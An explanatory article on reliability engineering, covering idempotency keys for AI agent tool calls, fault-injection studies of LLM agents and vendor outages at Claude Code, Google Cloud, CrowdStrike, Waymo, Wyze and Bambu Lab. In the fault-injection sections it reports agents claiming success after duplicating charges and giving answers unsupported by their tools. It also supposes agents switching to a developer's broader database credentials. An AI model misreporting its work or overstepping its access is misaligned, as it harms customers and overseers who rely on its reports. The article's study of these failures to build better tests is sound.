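The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives every request a number. Its *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of a feature that let a client resume an interrupted reply. The client now has to send the request again under a new number, so the service can't identify the second request as a repeat. This is fine for a search, but a repeated payment request could charge the customer twice.

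The payment needs its own request number, called an idempotency key. The program creates the number before the first attempt, saves it with the task, and sends it as one of the tool's inputs. The service stores the number with the result of the charge. When the same number arrives again, the service returns the stored result without charging the card again.

A database can use the same method. If an agent adding 10 items to a stock count of 50 repeats the change, the count becomes 70 instead of 60. The database can prevent this by saving the request number in a column that rejects duplicates, in the same transaction as the change. A repeated request then fails because its number is already there, and the database cancels the whole transaction. Setting the count to 60 is also safe to repeat, provided nobody has sold or added stock in the meantime.

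The number has to stay the same across retries but differ between separate payments. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) compute it from the agent's identity, the action, its contents and the time rounded to an interval. A retry that falls into the next interval therefore gets a new number and could charge the customer again. Two genuine, identical purchases within one interval get the same number, so the service would ignore the second. A random number that the program saves with each intended payment avoids both problems.

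The program should also manage the request number itself, because some models don't reuse it reliably and a payment shouldn't depend on how a prompt is worded. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave three OpenAI models a timed-out call, its valid request number and an unrelated number. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always chose the valid number. GPT-5.6 Luna chose it in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the unrelated number a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string".

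MCP servers can also mark a tool as safe to repeat with the same inputs. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), programs should assume that an unmarked tool is unsafe to repeat, and should trust the mark only if they trust the server. The mark is a hint, so a server could mistakenly put it on a tool that charges again when repeated.

### When checking first is not enough

If a service doesn't accept request numbers, the agent can look for the charge before trying again. This works if the charge has already gone through and the list of charges is up to date, but not if the first request is still on its way. For example, an agent might time out after 30 seconds, find no charge at 40 and send a second request at 45. If the first request then reaches the service at 90 seconds, the customer pays twice.

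Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that if an agent always completes its task after a lost request, checking cannot prevent it from sometimes duplicating an action unless it knows the longest possible delay. Until a delayed request takes effect, every check gives the same result as if the request had been lost. If the delay is long enough, the agent will therefore send a second request before the first takes effect, and the action will happen twice.

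Waiting helps if the delay is short and known. When delayed requests always arrived after 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes before checking completed 99% of Li's tasks without a duplicate. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a program that waited an hour completed only 84% this way. With the same range of delays, a program that used request numbers completed 92% and took less than a minute per task on average.

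### What happened when researchers broke the tools

Three experiments from 2026 deliberately introduced faults between agents and their tools. They measured success differently, so their percentages and scores are not comparable.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) ran 1,920 trials on 24 tasks, such as managing files and booking travel. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) ran two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model in three agent frameworks, which are programs that run the model and its tools. Li ran 25,930 trials with simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and similar work.

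| Experiment | Models | Faults | Without faults | With faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Two versions each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 | One timeout, missing tool, renamed input or wrong value per trial | Two runs of a task ended in the same state 63% of the time | 59–60% matched a fault-free run; 40% with a missing tool |
| Iannillo and colleagues | gpt-oss 20B and 120B | Errors, wrong results, delays and silence, mostly permanent | Average score of 8.08 out of 10 | 3.23 out of 10 |
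| Li | Nine, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | Lost replies, delayed or repeated requests, partial updates and others | 100% success without duplicates in a check of six models | 51–79%, depending on the model |

Iannillo and colleagues probably found a much larger effect than Kraishan mainly because their faults lasted longer. Kraishan's timeouts and wrong values affected a single call, so an agent could recover by trying again. About 91% of the faults in Iannillo and colleagues' mix were permanent. They based the mix on problem reports from public MCP projects, where people are more likely to report a fault that persists than one that disappears after a minute, so they describe it as a stress test. The larger model kept no more of its normal score than the smaller one.

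**Noticing the fault.** Kraishan's agents treated explicit errors as a problem 91% of the time but recognized plausible wrong values only 59% of the time. They also reported a problem in 27% of cases when the tool had worked correctly. Telling them to check every result made no measurable difference. The models tested are well behind the best of late 2026, which may notice more faults, but the result is a good reason to have the program check important values.

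**Inventing results.** Iannillo and colleagues counted answers that looked useful but had little or no support from the tools. These appeared in 27 of 450 runs with faults and 21 of 450 without, so the faults were not the main cause. Some of the answers may have been correct, which makes the count a poor measure of how often agents made up false results. In one run, the model did every unit conversion from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task.

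False reports of success were much more common in Li's experiment. In 90% of the 1,279 trials in which an agent duplicated an action, it reported the task as completed. An employer who relied on that report would usually have had no reason to look for a second charge.

The six strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of trials when the service had completed it but its reply was lost, because they usually checked before retrying. When the first request was delayed, they duplicated the action in 56% of trials. They duplicated 74% of actions when the network delivered a request twice, which produces no error message. Letting the agents use request numbers for every action that was unsafe to repeat cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

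Suppose a payment service stalls while 10,000 agents are each waiting for a charge to go through, then processes all the delayed requests. If the agents have no request numbers and behave as Li's did, about 5,600 customers pay twice. Repairing the service doesn't refund any of them, so this is a mixed failure.

The program can make a failure worse before the model makes any decision. When Li's program automatically repeated every failed call, the rate of success without duplicates fell from 72% to 50%. A program should automatically repeat only calls that read information or carry a request number.

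None of the three experiments measured how often agents replaced a failed tool with a more dangerous one. In Li's closest result, agents repeated irreversible actions, such as sending an email, without checking in 9.6% of trials, compared with 6.3% for reversible actions. The difference could be due to chance, but the agents showed no sign of taking more care when they couldn't undo an action.

### When many agents choose the same substitute

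Agents that use the same model, instructions and tools are likely to react to a fault in similar ways. MCP also recommends that servers list their tools in a fixed order, partly so that programs can reuse saved copies of the list. So if a popular search server fails, many agents may choose the same replacement within seconds.

Suppose 10,000 agents each send one search a minute to server A, while server B normally receives 2,000 searches a minute. If A fails and 80% of its agents switch to B, B receives 10,000 searches a minute, five times its usual load. If B fails too, the agents may all move to a third server. Spacing out retries would reduce the load on A when it returns, but B also needs a limit on how many requests it accepts.

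A shared substitute can also be dangerous even when it isn't overloaded. An agent might normally read a customer database through a read-only tool server. If that server fails, the agent could run a database command with the developer's own password, which may also permit deletions. If a thousand agents do this, they expose a thousand developers' accounts to mistakes that the tool server would have blocked.

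This kind of mass switch is an inference. There appears to be no public account of one, and the best evidence for it is indirect. Li found that two runs of the same model in the same situation chose the same first action after a timeout 82% of the time. But that action was usually a check rather than a switch, and real users give their agents different tasks. Responses to a failure also depend on the framework. Of the three frameworks Iannillo and colleagues tested, one usually switched tools, while the other two more often stopped using tools and answered.

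A company can reduce the risk by listing approved substitutes for each tool and having the program choose among them at random. For tools that make payments or other changes, it is usually safest to list no substitutes, because a second service won't recognize the first one's request numbers. The program should also check each tool against the current tool list before calling it. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that none of the agent programs tested did this. When someone removed a server, the model could still find that server's tools in the earlier conversation, and the program would call them. After the call failed, the model sometimes picked the wrong tool.

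### A test with pass marks

The tester needs a test copy of each service and a small program, called a proxy, that passes calls between the agent and its tools and can interfere with them. The test has four steps:

1. Run 20 typical tasks five times each through the proxy without any faults. Agents vary from run to run, so a single run is a poor baseline.
2. Repeat the tasks with one kind of fault at a time, and record which calls the fault affected.
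3. Count charges, emails and database changes in the services' own records, since the agent's report may be wrong.
4. For each wrong answer, check whether the agent later received information that contradicted it.

The last step draws on *SSCBench* (2026), which notes that two runs with the same fault and outcome can differ in what the agent could have known. If the agent ignored a contradiction, it may need a better model or a check in the program. If it had no way to discover the error, it needs a second source of information.

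No common standard sets pass marks. The ones below would suit an agent that handles money or customer records.

| Fault to introduce | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| One call fails, then the tool works again | Success rate no more than 10 percentage points below the baseline |
| The server never answers | In 100 of 100 runs, the agent stops waiting on time and reports what is missing |
| The answer arrives after the time limit | The program discards it in 100 of 100 runs |
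| The result has the wrong format | The program rejects it in 100 of 100 runs |
| A list is incomplete, or a number is wrong by 20–60% | The agent or program catches at least 95 of 100 before acting on them |
| The service completes an action, but the proxy drops the reply | Exactly one action in 300 of 300 runs |
| The proxy delivers a request 90 seconds late, or twice | Exactly one action in 300 of 300 runs |
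| The server stays down for the whole task | No unapproved substitute in 300 of 300 runs |

The first mark allows 10 points because chance alone can easily produce a five-point difference between two sets of 100 runs. The last three require 300 runs, as with a backup model, to show that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Kraishan's results suggest that an agent without extra checks would fail the test for wrong values by a wide margin. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) also includes tests with outdated and contradictory information, which a team could add if its agents combine several sources.

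A tool server can also be missing from the start. Claude Code begins a session without an organisation's remote tool servers if it can't confirm them. According to Anthropic's documentation, the `/status` command then reports the problem, and the servers connect once a later fetch succeeds, which may take up to an hour after the policy service recovers.

When the policy fetch fails, starting without the organisation's tool servers avoids connecting the agent to one that the organisation may have removed since the last fetch. But the model receives no error for a tool missing from its list, so it may use another one instead. Policy requests and model requests normally go to the same address, so a proxy used to test this has to block the former and let the latter through. The agent passes if `/status` reports the missing servers, the agent uses no unapproved substitute, and the servers connect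 after the next successful fetch. An unattended job should check for the tools it needs before it begins and stop if any are missing.

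## Checking the settings and data sent to every copy

A vendor service can do damage while it is working normally. If it sends every installed copy of a program a file that the program can't read, all the copies may crash while the vendor's own servers show no problems.

### A date that stopped Claude Code from starting

On 7 January 2026, Claude Code began to crash at startup because Anthropic had put a date in its release notes. Users pieced together the cause in bug reports, which commenters quote in sneilan1's *Claude Code CLI was broken*, a discussion on Hacker News:

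1. Anthropic released version 2.1.0 and added it to the release notes, a text file on GitHub. Earlier headings contained only a version number, but the new one read "2.1.0 (2026-01-07)".
2. Claude Code downloaded the file and saved a copy on the user's machine.
3. At startup, the program took the version numbers from the headings and sorted them, so that it could show recent changes.
4. The sorting function accepts "2.1.0" but not a version number followed by a date, so it returned an "Invalid Version" error.
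5. Nothing in the program handled the error, and the program crashed.

Copies still on older versions crashed too, because every version read the same file. One commenter pointed out that a pre-release test of version 2.1.0 might have passed, since it would have downloaded the old release notes.

Anthropic ended the fault by removing the date from the file on GitHub. It did not need to release a new program, and this edit was probably enough for most copies, because they downloaded the file again. A user had published four changes to the program's code that made it ignore the date, but each repaired only the machine on which somebody made it.

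Another workaround was to delete the saved file, put a harmless one with no version numbers in its place, and make it read-only. Making it read-only helped only if the program would otherwise have replaced the harmless file with the faulty one from GitHub. After Anthropic's correction, the same download would have replaced a faulty saved file if it finished before the program crashed. Otherwise, the user had to delete the file by hand. How many installations got stuck this way is unknown. People who had locked the file probably had to unlock it later to see new release notes.

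Release notes are optional, so a program that can't read them should start without them. Anthropic's notes for Claude Code versions 2.1.47 and 2.1.51 list three similar crashes, all caused by text files that people write and the program reads as data. One happened when an add-on's name was a number, such as 3000.

A stricter file format would also have helped. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the web version of the same release notes, keeps the version and date in separate fields, so changing one can't break the other.

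### Blank fields at Google and a missing value at CrowdStrike

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 also began with data that a program could not handle, but the program ran on Google's own servers. Service Control checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorized and within the customer's quota, or usage limit. Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces, gives this sequence:

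- **29 May:** Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. No existing policy used the new code, so the gradual release could not reveal that the code crashed on blank fields.
- **12 June, about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time:** A policy change with blank fields entered the database. Google copies this data worldwide almost instantly, so Service Control was crashing in every region within seconds.
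- **10 minutes later:** Engineers had found the cause. Google had built an off switch for the new check, and they began preparing to use it.
- **40 minutes later:** The off switch had reached every region, and the smaller ones began to recover.

In the large us-central1 region, so many Service Control processes restarted at the same time that they overloaded the database they all read from, and recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. Switching off the check did not end the outage immediately in the other regions either. Google's first short report, copied in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), puts their recovery at 12:48 p.m., about two hours after the outage started.

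This was a shared failure. Customers' programs received errors, but Google could make all the repairs on its own systems.

CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024 left customers with much more work to do on their machines. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a crash stops the whole computer. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a version of Falcon released that February included a new way to detect attacks. The definition of this detection method listed 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20.

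The mismatch did no harm for months because the four sets of detection rules CrowdStrike sent out between 5 March and 24 April had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position. The July file was the first to require a specific 21st value. When Falcon tried to read that value, it went past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

Falcon's kernel driver loads early in startup, so a restarted computer could crash again before anyone could use it. Someone had to start many of the machines in recovery mode and delete the file. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% as many Windows copies of Falcon were online as before it. Macs and Linux computers do not use the file and were unaffected, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

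### When the program itself is faulty

A bad program version reaches only the copies that install it, but correcting it means changing the program on each one. On 31 January 2026, Anthropic identified a memory leak in Claude Code 2.1.27, which made the program keep taking memory without releasing it. Anthropic's *Some users are experiencing memory leaks in Claude Code 2.1.27* (2026) records the identification at 20:18 UTC, a fix at 20:41 and the end of the incident at 21:06. Anthropic instructed users to update to version 2.1.29.

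A corrected version existed at 21:06, but each copy still had the leak until it installed that version and restarted. Users on 2.1.26 or earlier did not need the update. The release notes would not have helped anyone recognize the fix, because the only entry for 2.1.29 is about slow startup when resuming certain sessions.

| Incident | What the vendor sent | What failed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
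| Claude Code, 7 January 2026 | Release notes with a date in a heading | The program on users' machines, whatever its version | An edit to one file, and perhaps the deletion of some saved copies |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | A policy with blank fields | Google's servers in every region | An off switch, then relief for the overloaded database |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A detection file that needed a missing value | Windows on customers' machines | A corrected file, and repairs at machines that could not start |
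| Claude Code 2.1.27, 31 January 2026 | A program with a memory leak | Copies that had installed it | A new version on each of those copies |

Vendors often test programs more carefully than data. According to The Stack, CrowdStrike tried new program versions on its own staff and then on early adopters, and let customers choose which machines received them first, but it did none of this for its rapid detection updates. CrowdStrike correctly describes these updates as configuration data rather than code, yet the distinction offers little protection because data can make a program run code that it has never run before.

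### Testing the file with the program that will read it

Testing the program alone would have missed the January, Google and CrowdStrike faults, since each needed a particular file to trigger it. The vendor therefore has to test every new file with the actual program, including the older versions that customers still use.

CrowdStrike checked the July file before sending it, using a separate program called the Content Validator. But the validator was also written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values, so the file passed. Loading the file into Falcon on a test computer and then triggering the new rule would have exposed the crash.

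The test also has to use realistic values. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the 21st field, so none made Falcon read that field. The company has since added tests that put a specific value in every field and expanded its fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs.

For a simple settings file, these tests take little time. A vendor with ten program versions in use on five operating systems has 50 combinations to test. If each takes 20 seconds, one computer can run them all in about 17 minutes, and 50 computers can finish in 20 seconds.

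### Checking again on the device

A file can still go wrong after the vendor has tested it, for example if a download stops halfway, so each copy of the software needs its own check. In late July 2024, CrowdStrike added two checks to Falcon's code. One stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list of values, and the other confirms that the list has as many values as the file requires. Either check could have made Falcon reject the faulty rule instead of crashing that July.

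How a copy handles a file that fails the check depends on the file's purpose. It can ignore faulty release notes, or skip one bad entry in a list and use the rest. Claude Code used to reject a whole list of plugins if one was in an unfamiliar format. Since April 2026, it has loaded the list and asked users to update Claude Code if they try to install that plugin, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.120*.

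Security rules need more care. Google has promised to make Service Control fail open when one of its checks breaks. That is sensible for quotas, since at worst some customers exceed their allowance for an hour, but it would be dangerous for authorization, because it might let in people without permission. Likewise, an agent that receives an unreadable policy should keep the last valid one and warn the user instead of discarding its rules, much as Claude Code does when a policy does not arrive.

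### Keeping the last good version

A format check can't catch every fault, because a file may be valid and still crash the program. The copy can protect itself by keeping the old file until the new one has proved itself:

1. Save the new file beside the old one and check its format.
2. Before loading the new file, write a marker to disk to show that a trial has begun.
3. Load the file and run normally.
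4. After ten minutes without a crash, delete the marker and treat the new file as good.
5. If the marker is still there at the next start, assume that the trial failed, return to the old file and tell the vendor.

The ten-minute wait matters because some faults do not appear immediately. Falcon loaded the file without crashing, then crashed when Windows next sent it a certain kind of notification. A memory leak may take hours to cause trouble, so it would probably still pass this test. A power cut during the trial would also leave the marker behind, so the program could allow two failed starts before it reverts.

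The same method works for whole programs. On 25 April 2026, Claude Code 2.1.120 crashed when people resumed an earlier session. Pingoru's *Claude Code v2.1.120 Crashes on Startup* (2026) lists the incident as lasting 50 minutes and reports that Anthropic set its automatic updates to return affected copies to version 2.1.119 at their next check. This was possible because the copies could still start new sessions.

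An update can also fail partway through. On Windows, a failed Claude Code update sometimes left the machine without Claude Code. It now keeps the old version and restores it automatically if an update fails, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.217*.

### How many copies a staged release protects

In a staged release, the vendor sends a change to a small share of copies, waits, and continues only if those copies still work. Suppose a vendor has one million copies, and a bad file breaks every copy that receives it. The vendor notices the problem and stops the release after 30 minutes. The number of broken copies depends on how quickly the vendor sent out the file.

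| How copies receive the file | Broken after a full release | Broken with a 1% first stage |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor sends it to all of them immediately | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Each copy checks once an hour | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| Each copy checks once a day | About 20,800 | About 208 |

The last two rows assume that the copies check at evenly spread times. At 1,100 repairs a day, the repairs after an immediate release would take 909 days. Releasing to 1% of copies first would cut that to about nine days.

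The first stage has to last longer than the vendor takes to notice a fault. If the vendor waits only 15 minutes before sending the file to everyone, a fault that takes 30 minutes to notice will still reach all one million copies.

A crashed copy may be unable to report the fault, so the vendor should watch for copies that stop making contact. It should count copies in the first stage separately. The number of connected copies of CrowdStrike's software normally varies by about 1% from week to week. If CrowdStrike sent a bad file to 1% of its customers' machines and they all crashed, the drop in the total could look like ordinary variation.

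A small first stage can also miss a fault that affects only unusual machines. Aident AI's *Claude Code 2.1.243 Segfaults on Linux* (2026) describes a fault of this kind, in which Claude Code 2.1.242 and 2.1.243 crashed in August 2026 on some Linux computers with a recent version of a basic system library. If one copy in 10,000 is vulnerable, a random stage of 10,000 copies has about a 37% chance of including none of them (0.9999^10,000). A vendor can improve its chances of catching such faults by deliberately including machines with rare or very new system software.

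A vendor needs to release data in stages, even if it already releases the program that way. Google released the new code region by region but sent the policy everywhere within seconds. It has since promised to send out such data gradually, leaving time to detect problems. CrowdStrike now releases its detection files in stages too, with a waiting period after each stage, and lets customers choose when and where they receive the files.

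Claude Code users can choose a "stable" channel, which is typically about a week behind the latest version and skips releases with serious faults. This gives some protection from faulty program updates, but it would not have prevented the January crash, because old and new versions all read the same release notes.

### When a security fix can't wait

When a vendor sends a change in stages, most copies get it later. The delay hardly matters for release notes, but it can leave copies exposed when the change blocks an attack already under way. CrowdStrike had a real reason to send its detection files fast, because it designed them for responding to new threats without a new program version.

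Suppose a vendor limits a security fix to 1% of its million copies for the first hour and 10% for the second, then sends it to the rest. That leaves 990,000 copies unprotected in the first hour and 900,000 in the second, or 1.89 million copy-hours in total. If attackers break into one in 100,000 unprotected copies each hour, the delay allows about 19 break-ins.

But the stages limit the damage if the fix is faulty. If a faulty fix would break every copy it reached, stopping it at the 1% stage saves 990,000 copies. If one break-in is as bad as 100 crashes, the stages are worthwhile when the chance of a faulty fix is more than 19 × 100/990,000, or about 1 in 520.

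The table repeats the calculation for a faster attack, and for a single ten-minute stage at 1%.

| Break-ins per hour | Delay | Extra break-ins | Staging is worthwhile if the chance of a faulty fix exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 copies | Two hours | 19 | 1 in 520 |
| 1 in 100,000 copies | Ten minutes | 2 | 1 in 6,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 copies | Two hours | 1,890 | 1 in 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 copies | Ten minutes | 165 | 1 in 60 |

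A short first stage is therefore usually better than none. Sending a fix to everyone immediately makes sense only during a very fast attack, and only if the vendor has tested the fix well. But the ten-minute stage works only if the vendor can automatically detect a wave of crashes within that time, rather than after 30 minutes as in the earlier example. Even then, it will miss slower faults such as memory leaks.

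The calculation leaves out the risk that attackers get the fix during the first stage and study it to learn about the weakness while most copies are still exposed. This is another reason to keep the stages short for security fixes.

### Letting a broken copy fetch the correction

Correcting a file on the server helps only the copies of a program that can still download it. A program should therefore check for corrections before it reads any saved data that could crash it. If Claude Code had always downloaded the release notes before reading the saved ones, Anthropic's edit would have repaired every copy that was online.

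An update command inside the program is not enough, because a fault can stop the program before the command runs. In the August crash on Linux, Claude Code failed before it could display its version number. The installer still worked because it was a separate program, but by default it downloaded the same faulty version. Aident AI, which sells tools for agents, advised users to run the installer with the stable channel selected.

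Deliberate restrictions can also block repairs. Since June 2026, an organisation has been able to set a range of approved Claude Code versions, and a copy outside that range exits at startup. According to Anthropic (2026), the commands to update, install and diagnose the program still work, so a user with an unapproved version can replace it.

The safest arrangement is a small updater that runs separately from the main program, needs no sign-in and reads only a signed list of versions. Even this updater can lose contact with the vendor, for instance if a certificate it relies on expires.

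Security software that loads before the network is harder to fix. After two or three crashes in a row, it could start without its latest detection files and download new ones. The computer would be less protected for a few minutes, and an attacker able to crash it on purpose could break in during that time. Loading the last working detection files instead would reduce this risk, because the computer would lose only its newest protections.

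## Bringing the copies back after the service returns

When a vendor repairs its servers, all the installed copies that lost contact try to reconnect. If they try at the same moment, they can overload the service and take it down again. Some copies may reconnect but carry out old commands or show their owners somebody else's data, and others cannot reconnect at all.

### The reconnection surge

Suppose a vendor has two million copies of a device, and its sign-in service can handle 5,000 requests a second. A brief fault closes every connection, and each copy then retries every 10 seconds until it gets a reply. Together they send 200,000 requests a second, 40 times what the service can handle.

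If discarding the extra requests took no work, the service would still sign in 5,000 copies a second and finish in 400 seconds. But many services queue requests. With 100,000 requests in the queue, each new one waits 20 seconds. If a copy times out after 10 seconds, then by the time the service reaches its request, the copy no longer accepts a reply to it and has already sent another. The service can therefore run at full capacity while hardly any copies get back in.

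To avoid this, each copy can pick a random moment in the next 10 minutes for its first attempt. The two million copies then send about 3,300 requests a second, which leaves a third of the service's capacity free. However, the average copy stays offline for five minutes, even if the fault lasted only 20 seconds. That hardly matters for a thermostat that holds its last setting, but the owner of a doorbell might miss a visitor. A copy could also connect immediately when its owner presses a button, since only a small share of owners will usually do so in the same minute.

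The vendor has to count every request a copy makes as it reconnects. A copy that signs in, fetches its settings and uploads stored data makes at least three. If the same servers handle all of them, six million requests take at least 20 minutes at full capacity, so spreading the reconnections over 10 minutes is not enough.

Restarted devices can put an especially heavy load on a vendor's servers. When Yadav and colleagues restarted their test devices one by one, the devices generated as much traffic in five minutes as they had in the hour after an earlier reconnection. The Nest smoke alarm, which normally sent about 180 bytes a day, generated about 35,000 in those five minutes, more than six months' worth. The researchers also used each device once after restarting it, which accounts for some of the traffic. But a vendor that plans for normal traffic could badly underestimate the load when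 power returns to a city and thousands of devices start together.

### Waits that grow and vary

In a longer outage, the first attempt fails and the copies must retry. Waiting longer after each failure reduces the load but does not spread the requests out. If two million copies lose their connections together and wait exactly 10 seconds, then 20, then 40, they all retry at the same moments, and each burst takes the service nearly seven minutes to handle.

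Random waits break up these bursts. In one common method, each copy picks a random wait between zero and a limit, and doubles the limit after each failure until it reaches a maximum. In a long outage, the maximum determines how many requests arrive:

| Longest wait | Average wait | Requests per second from two million copies | Average delay once the service is back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 66,700 | Unpredictable, because the service is overloaded |
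| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 6,700 | Unpredictable, because the service is overloaded at first |
| 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 3,300 | About 7 minutes |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1,100 | 20 minutes |

A one-minute maximum wait between retries is reasonable for a program with a few thousand users, but here it would produce 13 times as many requests as the service can handle. The right maximum depends on the number of copies, which grows as the vendor sells more. The vendor cannot change the setting in copies that are offline.

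Having the service reply with a short refusal that includes a wait time is more flexible. HTTP, the standard protocol of the web, has a field for this called Retry-After. The vendor can then lengthen the waits during a surge and shorten them as the load falls. The copies still need their own growing random waits, because a service that is completely down can't send a refusal.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

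A temporary shock can overload a service, and the service's own reactions can then keep it overloaded long after the shock has ended. Researchers call this a metastable failure.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated server that handles an average of 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients that get no reply within nine seconds resend the request, up to three times. The researchers raised the load to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds and then returned it to normal, but the queue was still full ten minutes later.

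The queue stays full because senders give up after nine seconds and repeat their requests. Once about 90 requests are waiting, a new one takes about that long to reach the front. Each original request can then become four, so a normal load of 9.5 requests a second can become 38. When the researchers cut the rate of new requests to eight a second, the queue emptied quickly. A vendor may therefore have to turn away some copies for a while, even though its service could normally handle them all.

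Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, reproduced the problem with a simulated server that can handle 35 requests per step and normally receives 30. After a large enough surge, the server wasted much of its capacity on repeats of requests it had already answered, and the number of unanswered requests kept growing. They found two cures. Lengthening the wait between retries delays some requests. Serving original requests before repeats avoided that delay, so they prefer it. But the server must be able to tell originals from repeats, so before any outage the vendor has to set up the copies to mark their repeats.

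Farahbakhsh and colleagues note that this failure can still happen when the number of retries is limited. In Alvaro and colleagues' simulation, each client stopped after three retries, but the server stayed overloaded because new requests kept arriving, timing out and producing retries of their own.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a survey of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including Amazon and Google. Retries were the most common reason the overload continued, sustaining it in more than half of the incidents. The survey covered cloud systems in general rather than fleets of home devices, but these devices also retry, often in much larger numbers.

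According to Farahbakhsh and colleagues, incident reports repeatedly show that only drastic measures, such as restarting the system or cutting off communication, stop a metastable failure. A vendor therefore needs a way to shut out all its copies and readmit them in groups. If the service in the first example admits 4,000 copies a second, all two million can return in a little over eight minutes.

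### A surge that began with a power cut

A surge can also begin while the vendor's servers are working normally. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for replies and added to the congestion.

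A Waymo director told the city's supervisors in March 2026 that the cars coped well at first, according to The Voice of San Francisco. By the evening, the cars were encountering more dark junctions, and their requests increasingly overloaded the remote staff.

Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide at the time of the hearing, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). If each request takes an operator one minute, the 70 operators can answer 70 requests a minute. That is ample if each car makes one request a day, which is about two a minute across the fleet. But if 700 cars in one city each make a request every five minutes, they make 140 a minute, twice what the operators can answer. Waymo acknowledged that it had introduced the confirmation rules during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet.

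Wang (2026) reports in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. KQED reports more than 1,500 cars, but the data probably count stoppages, and one car could have stopped several times.

A 911 dispatcher also spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for first responders. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo blamed the hotline's slow answers on the surge in requests from cars too. This suggests that the hotline and the service handling those requests shared staff or equipment. An emergency line needs its own staff because people are most likely to call it when the cars are in trouble. A California law passed in 2024 gave operators of driverless cars until 1 July 2026 to provide a line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

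During the blackout, Waymo paused its service in the area, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. Some cars needed help on site. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two.

Making cars wait longer between requests would not have solved this problem, because a car in the middle of a junction can't wait 10 minutes before asking again. Waymo has since updated its cars with more information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. One message about a power cut could replace thousands of separate requests, but an error in that message could affect every car.

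### Recoveries that did new harm

Wyze's home cameras went offline for several hours early on 16 February 2024 because of a fault at AWS. As the cameras came back, about 13,000 users received preview images from other people's cameras, according to Wyze's *Update on Investigation of 2/16/24 Security Issue* (2024). Of these, 1,504 users tapped on an image. Most taps only enlarged it, but some could have opened a video.

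Wyze traced the mix-up to a recently added caching library, outside software that keeps recently used data in memory so that the service doesn't have to look it up again. When the cameras all reconnected at once, the library mismatched cameras and users and connected some data to the wrong accounts.

While it investigated, Wyze shut off the part of the app that showed recorded events. It then added another check before a user can see a video, and stopped using the cache to match users with cameras. The service now has to look up each match, which adds work during a surge. Wyze may therefore have to let cameras reconnect more slowly.

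The damage from the outage was temporary, but Wyze can't undo a stranger seeing inside someone's home. A load test should therefore check whether the service sends each user the right data, as well as how fast it replies. The tester can give each simulated camera a unique number, reconnect all the cameras at once, and count how many users receive a number from someone else's camera. The service should withhold any image whose owner it can't confirm.

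Bambu Lab's 3D printers had a different problem when their cloud service returned. The service failed twice on 15 August 2023, for 67 minutes and then for 12, and some printers started jobs that nobody had just requested. Bambu Lab's *Initial Investigation in the Bambu Cloud Temporary Outage* (2023) suggested that the service had sent jobs without receiving confirmation and then sent them again, although the printers had already finished them. Three days after the outage, Bambu Lab's *Update for Cloud Downtime* (2023) gave a fuller explanation:

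1. One of the service's connections for sending messages to printers timed out.
2. The software reported that it had reconnected, but it had not.
3. Commands to start printing piled up.
4. The service detected a second connection failure and reconnected properly.
5. It sent out all the waiting commands, and printers that were idle began to print.

Bambu Lab's desktop program made the outage worse by immediately retrying failed print requests, which sent the service more requests than it could handle.

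Some owners woke up to failed prints or second copies of finished objects, according to TechRadar's *Did your 3D printer start printing all on its own?* (2023). Some printers were damaged when they tried to print on top of an object still on the plate. Bambu Lab promised spare parts and filament, the plastic the printers use, to the owners of those printers. This was a mixed failure because reconnecting the service did not repair the damaged printers.

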